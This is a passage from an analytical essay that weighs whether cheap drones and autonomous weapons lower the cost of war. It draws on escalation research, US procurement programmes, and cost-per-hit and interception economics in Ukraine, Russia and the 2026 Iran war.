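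Real events have sometimes followed the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

A government may also be readier to take risks when losing a weapon costs it less. In later work, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk about this research. In a separate survey of experts and the public, CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017), almost 70% of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory, AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports. Drones may therefore reduce the political cost of each incident but increase the number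 of incidents, so the total political cost could rise or fall.

Lower risk can also make a threat less convincing. Given a choice between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft, some wargame participants chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams wanted to send both. The preference for a crewed aircraft is a problem for the coercion strategy, because a government trying to force a concession wants its opponent to believe it will accept losses. It is unclear whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as the Americans did.

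Schneider and Macdonald surveyed 2,148 American adults in November 2015 for *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Respondents read short scenarios and chose between a crewed strike, an uncrewed strike, either or neither. Details of the scenarios varied at random, and the danger to aircrew had by far the largest effect on respondents' choices. When it was high, 58% chose uncrewed aircraft, compared with 23% when it was low. But when the danger to civilians was high, 25% preferred crewed aircraft and 16% preferred uncrewed aircraft.

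Schneider and Macdonald estimated that using drones might increase approval of air strikes by only 10–15%. Respondents tended to reject strikes on unimportant targets whatever the aircraft, and of the real adversaries in the survey, they were least willing to strike China. Many also knew little about drones and might have answered differently if they had learned more. Over half failed to recognise the Predator as an armed uncrewed aircraft, and 67% wrongly thought drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to survive in dangerous airspace.

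Only part of this evidence applies to cheap autonomous weapons. A government that won't retaliate for the loss of a $4 million Predator is unlikely to retaliate for the loss of a $35,000 drone, although Lin-Greenberg thinks repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response. But the Predator in the wargames was unarmed, and people fly Predators remotely. Neither the wargames nor the 2015 survey tested how people react when a machine that no one is controlling hits the wrong target. Schneider and Macdonald associate this political risk with cheap autonomy, and the survey respondents' reluctance to use drones near civilians suggests it could be serious.

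### What the United States is buying

American purchases in 2025 and 2026 have partly followed Schneider and Macdonald's advice. The LUCAS drone comes closest to what they want for a great-power war. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. According to Steckler, the company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon is also backing Drone Dominance, a competition to supply small drones, with more than $1 billion in contracts. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase by more than ten points.

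The Pentagon launched an earlier attempt, the Replicator programme, in 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason for the shortfall. The programme had no budget line of its own, so the services supplied the money, made the team use their existing contracts and helped choose the aircraft. Going by Schneider and Macdonald's book, one would expect much the same of a new weapon without a sponsor inside a service.

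The CCA fits Schneider and Macdonald's advice less well. It complements crewed fighters, as they recommend, but it is fairly expensive and is supposed to survive. The Air Force now plans at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). At $25 million each, they would cost $12.5 billion before weapons and upkeep. In late 2025 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, was leaning towards a simpler and cheaper second batch (Tirpak 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*), which would move the programme closer to the advice. The military also continues to order top-end crewed fighters. In September 2026 the Navy chose Boeing, which is already making the Air Force's F-47, to build its next one, the F/A-XX (Losey 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*).

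Making drones complement crewed aircraft has proved difficult. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, writes that the Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Apache crews were already too busy to manage it. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

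Steckler lists eight kinds of obstacle to wider use: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Some of these protect against the dangers of cheap autonomy. For example, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Steckler would keep meaningful human authority even though it slows operations. Steckler would also modernise testing rather than abandon it, and is wary of the Pentagon's 2025 decision to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74%.

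Industry may be the hardest obstacle to overcome in time. The Army wants to buy and build millions of drones within two or three years, but American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the bureaucratic and political resistance. Manufacturers would still need those supplies, however, and in a war with China they would depend on the enemy for them.

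## Whether cheap weapons have made war cheaper since 2022

Russia has fired tens of thousands of cheap drones at Ukraine since 2022, and Iran has used the same kind of weapon against Israel and the Gulf states. Schneider and Macdonald's article covers neither campaign, but both are fair tests of its argument. Cheap weapons make war cheaper only if their low price leads to a low cost per hit, and if stopping them then costs the defender more than launching them costs the attacker. The saving must also lower the total cost of the war and, finally, affect who wins. Critics of cheap drones dispute different steps in this sequence, and those discussed here are responding to drone enthusiasts in general, not to this article.

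### What a hit costs

Dividing a weapon's price by its chance of hitting gives the cost of a hit. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calculates this cost for Russia's one-way attack drones. Russia launched more than 14,700 of them between September 2022 and December 2024, most of them Shaheds, and about one in ten reached its target. Price estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000 per drone. CSIS used $35,000, which makes the cost of each hit $350,000. Russia's Kh-22 cruise missile reached its target about 95% of the time but cost around $1 million per hit.

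The missile delivers explosive at a much lower cost per pound. It carries about 2,200 pounds and the Shahed about 110, so on these figures Russia paid about $450 for each pound that arrived by missile and $3,200 for each pound that arrived by drone. The Shahed is a cheap way to hit many soft targets, but it is poorly suited to destroying a single strong one.

Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and Ivan Zaccagnini object at this step. They argue that air defences still beat drones, so drones give an attacker no real advantage. The record of Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2s supports this. They hit large targets early in the war but became less effective once Russia improved its air defences and jamming. However, a TB2 is meant to return, whereas an attacker expects to lose every one-way drone and only needs enough of them to reach their targets. At CSIS's prices, a hit with a Shahed drone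 costs less than a hit with a Kh-22 missile unless defenders stop more than 96.5% of the drones.

Hit rates have changed since then. In one week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's newer jet-powered Shaheds and neutralised 91% of its other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. If every drone that got past the defences hit something, an ordinary $35,000 Shahed cost about $389,000 per hit ($35,000 ÷ 0.09). A jet-powered Shahed could cost 2.6 times as much to buy, or about $89,000, and have the same cost per hit. That cost per hit is a minimum, because some drones that get through miss or crash. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, since "neutralised" probably includes drones that jamming sent off course.

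Ukraine pays more for its own long-range drones, up to $80,000 each. The journalist David Axe, writing for CEPA, a think tank, cites a finding that under 10% of Ukrainian munitions reach a target. If 10% of the $80,000 drones got through, Ukraine would spend $800,000 for each one that reached a target. Axe calculates that a raid by 150 drones costs $12 million and delivers about as much explosive as two or three American Tomahawks, which would cost $4 million to $6 million. But the United States won't supply Tomahawks, so Ukraine uses cheap drones partly as a substitute for a better weapon.

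### Casualties, tanks and pilots

Most of the drones at the front are small. They include first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. According to Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an army could buy more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. If one in ten hit its target, 130 drones would score 13 hits. That rate is an assumption, not taken from combat records, and the comparison leaves out the pilots' pay and training.

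Figures for what small drones achieve seem to conflict. The airpower analyst Justin Bronk writes in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that they cause up to 70% of casualties on some parts of the front. Mandle writes in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2026) that FPVs destroy only 10–15% of vehicles. Davis cites reports that they account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

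All three could be right, because they measure different things. The casualty figures cover people, and since mid-2023 both armies have relied on small groups of infantry, who are easy targets for quadcopters. Mandle adds that most FPV strikes come after a mine or missile has stopped the vehicle, so the drones' share depends on which weapon is credited with the loss. The T-90 figure covers a single model, whose losses may not resemble those of trucks or older tanks. Mandle's essay appeared in August 2026, but most of its evidence dates from 2024 or early 2025.

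Cheap drones have not saved much labour. In a 2025 assessment for the Hoover Institution, Schneider wrote that humans still piloted almost all the drones over Ukraine and Russia at some point. Mandle points out that both armies were running critically short of soldiers while their factories produced millions of drones.

Autonomy has eased this only a little. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, published in March 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, still described human attention as the limiting factor and proposed letting one person control several drones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who wants the United States to buy many more cheap drones, said in 2026 that such drones still tended to be remotely piloted or "fire-and-forget", according to Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran*. The basic Shahed is fire-and-forget, so it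 needs no pilot, but its operators can't control it after launch.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is the interceptor's price, multiplied by the number of shots needed, divided by the price of the attacking weapon. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, estimate that stopping a weapon like the Shahed often costs 5 to 100 times as much as firing it. The cheapest method in Ukraine costs far less. In *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, Mukhina (2026) reports that the foundation of Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian volunteer fundraiser, puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at between $2,000 and $4 million.

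| Method | Cost per shot | Ratio to a $35,000 drone, if the first shot hits |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 |
| AIM-9X missile | just over $1 million | about 29 |
| Coyote, a cheaper American interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Cheapest Ukrainian method | $2,000 | 0.06 |

Defenders often fire more than one interceptor at each missile. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann assumed 2.5 interceptors for each Iranian ballistic missile aimed at the United Arab Emirates, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. At that rate, Patriot interceptors would cost $10 million per incoming missile. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, puts the price of an Iranian ballistic missile at $1 million to $2 million, Middle East Eye reports. The defender would therefore spend 5 to 10 times as much as the attacker.

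The ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost omits the value of whatever the drone would have destroyed, so a bad ratio doesn't prove that the defender is wasting money. Suppose a $35,000 drone has an even chance of destroying a parked Reaper worth $30 million. The expected loss is $15 million, so a $4 million Patriot that is likely to hit is well worth firing. The better objection to using Patriots this way is their scarcity. By Horowitz and Kahn's count, Lockheed made only about 600 in 2025, and a battery that fires one at a drone has one fewer for the next ballistic missile.

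Cheap interceptors largely remove both problems. If Ukraine needed five $2,000 interceptors for each drone, it would spend $10,000, less than a third of the price of an ordinary Shahed. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, and its attacks then declined noticeably.

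The advantage lasted only a few weeks. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's interception rate fell because its new interceptors for jets were not yet in mass production. By 6 December Ukraine was stopping 80% of the jets, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The historical cases would lead one to expect this kind of copying and countering. Russia stayed ahead by making its cheap drones faster, which presumably also made them more expensive.

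### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

Marcel Plichta, a researcher at the University of St Andrews, thinks earlier scholars assumed too readily that air defences could deal with drones. In *Precise mass in action*, Plichta (2025) examined Ukraine's one-way drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites between June 2022 and January 2025, using journalists' and independent researchers' records of the strikes and damage. Plichta concludes that the drones imposed severe costs on Russia even though they were vulnerable to air defence.

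Much of that cost came from having to guess where the next attack would land. Russia has plenty of air defence systems, but not enough to cover the largest country in the world. In a summary for Asia Times, Plichta writes that it put some on Moscow rooftops in early 2023 and later moved others to reassure the public. Comparing drone prices with interceptor prices leaves out both these deployments and the damage from the strikes. NATO officials said in April 2024 that strikes had temporarily halted about 15% of Russia's refining capacity, and independent estimates put the damage to oil facilities from late 2024 to early 2025 at more than $700 million.

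Axe is less impressed. An estimate in the CEPA article puts the damage from six months of refinery strikes at $863 million, about 0.9% of half a year's oil export revenue at the 2024 level of $189 billion a year. Axe also counts around 130 raids on Russian oil in 2025. If each cost $12 million, six months of them would have cost Ukraine $780 million, almost as much as the damage. This rough sum probably overstates Ukraine's spending, and it excludes what Russia spent on defence. Still, it suggests that the raids did not cost Russia much more in repairs than Ukraine spent on them.

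The attacks grew in 2026. According to *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure*, an article in Hoffmann's newsletter, about 40% of Russia's export capacity was offline at the worst point, partly because of a pipeline closure and tanker seizures. In June hundreds of drones overwhelmed Moscow's air defences and hit refineries. That month the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine's drone campaign against Russia's energy infrastructure takes a toll* reported that Russia had still adapted well enough to keep the campaign from changing the course of the war.

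### Iran's wars with Israel and the United States

Iran came close to deliberately testing Schneider and Macdonald's theory. Schneider writes in the Hoover Institution assessment that Iran built its drones and missiles on the assumption that cost mattered more than range, precision or lethality. During the twelve-day war of 2025, Schneider granted that "quality seems to be winning over quantity", since few Iranian weapons were getting past Israeli and American defences. But stopping one large Iranian volley in 2024 had cost Israel about $1.35 billion, and Schneider expected cost to matter more the longer a war went on.

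The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was a longer test. Iran and its proxies launched about 4,400 one-way drones before a ceasefire on 7 April, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. At $20,000 to $50,000 each, the drones cost $88 million to $220 million in total. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* records that the United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in the first eight days of March. Defenders stopped about 90% of the 4,400 drones, so roughly 440 got through.

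Those few drones, together with Iran's missiles, did a lot of damage. One drone attack killed six American service members. FPRI (2026) reports that by 10 March the coalition had lost an early-warning radar in Qatar and radars for its THAAD missile defences in several countries. Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 17%, and commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. A low cost per hit is worth much more when the target is as valuable as an oil terminal. Over nearly the same period Russia launched more than twice as many drones at Ukraine, with a similar share getting through, and achieved less. The Washington Institute attributes the difference to geography, because critical targets in the Gulf are only 100 to 300 km from the launch sites.

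The defenders also ran down their stocks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors, about half of its total, to protect Israel. CSIS analysts estimated in Stars and Stripes (2026) that by late July it had roughly a third of its prewar Patriots left. THAAD is designed to stop ballistic missiles, and the same analysts say there is no good alternative to THAAD and Patriot for that job. So much of the shortage came from Iranian ballistic missiles that cost over a million dollars each, though people sometimes blame cheap drones.

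By October the war had cost the Pentagon $47.1 billion, including nearly $30 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026). The total excludes repairs to damaged bases. Dividing it by the price of Iran's drones would give a large but meaningless ratio, because the total includes everything the United States fired at Iran. The bombing also damaged or destroyed as much as 85% of Iran's drone arsenal and drone industry, by American estimates.

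Schneider's forecast was partly right. Iran was still launching 20 to 50 drones a day in early April, after weeks of bombardment, and the Pentagon has since requested $95 billion for munitions in its fiscal 2027 budget. But Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iranian attacks never slowed American and allied operations. Cheap weapons let Iran keep fighting and gave it bargaining power, but they could not protect the country from expensive aircraft.

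The United States used its own cheap drone, LUCAS, on the first day of the war. Horowitz and Kahn argue in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026) that the $800 million spent on about 400 Tomahawks would have bought 23,000 LUCAS drones. They still call the expensive weapons indispensable and want the military to use LUCAS so that it can save them for the hardest targets, which is close to Schneider and Macdonald's advice. Fielding LUCAS in eighteen months was an achievement, but it doesn't show that the drone made the air campaign any cheaper.

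### Who wins

Mandle argues that drones are not revolutionary because they have not changed strategic outcomes, countermeasures are catching up and people still have to control them. Schneider and Macdonald also think a tactical advantage is not enough to make a weapon revolutionary, and Schneider agreed in 2025 that drones had brought neither Russia nor Ukraine victory. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (2026) that Russia has become much better at finding and striking targets but struggles to turn this into breakthroughs. They add that its drones complement artillery without replacing it.

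Staying in the war is arguably a strategic outcome in itself. Ukraine was short of artillery shells at the end of 2023 and used drones to fill the gap, and three years later it is still fighting a much larger country. This is what Schneider and Macdonald mean by a lower cost for the same military effort. But Russia soon had cheap drones too. When both sides make the same saving, neither becomes much better able to outlast the other, and the side with the larger economy and population regains its advantage.

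Bronk's objection matters most for the advice on great-power war. Short-range drones suit Ukraine, where the front is a long, thinly held line on land and neither side controls the air. A war in the Pacific would depend much more on aircraft, ships and long-range missiles. China has the world's biggest drone industry but has given priority to crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. Bronk fears that the United States will lose its slim lead in these by concentrating on drones.

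This argument is strong against sending quadcopters to the Pacific but weaker against Schneider and Macdonald, who include missiles, mines and decoys among their cheap systems and want to keep the crewed forces. Horowitz and Kahn would build the longest-range versions of LUCAS for the region. The Shahed, which LUCAS copies, can fly roughly 1,000 miles, but a slow drone would still have to get through Chinese air defences, and neither Ukraine nor Iran has tested whether it could.

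Cheap drones have had their clearest political success in a smaller war. Between 2015 and 2022 the Houthis, a Yemeni movement with no air force, carried out more than 350 drone strikes and about 1,000 missile and rocket attacks, many of them deep inside Saudi Arabia. The Saudis, who had intervened to defeat the Houthis, accepted a truce in 2022. The following year they restored relations with Iran, the Houthis' supplier, reportedly in return for a promise to stop the attacks. Saudi Arabia was fighting a war of choice and could leave it, while neither Russia nor Ukraine has been willing to give up its main aims. Schneider and Macdonald recommend costlier weapons under close control for limited coercion of this kind. The Houthis managed it with cheap ones, perhaps because they had less to fear from escalation than a great power would.
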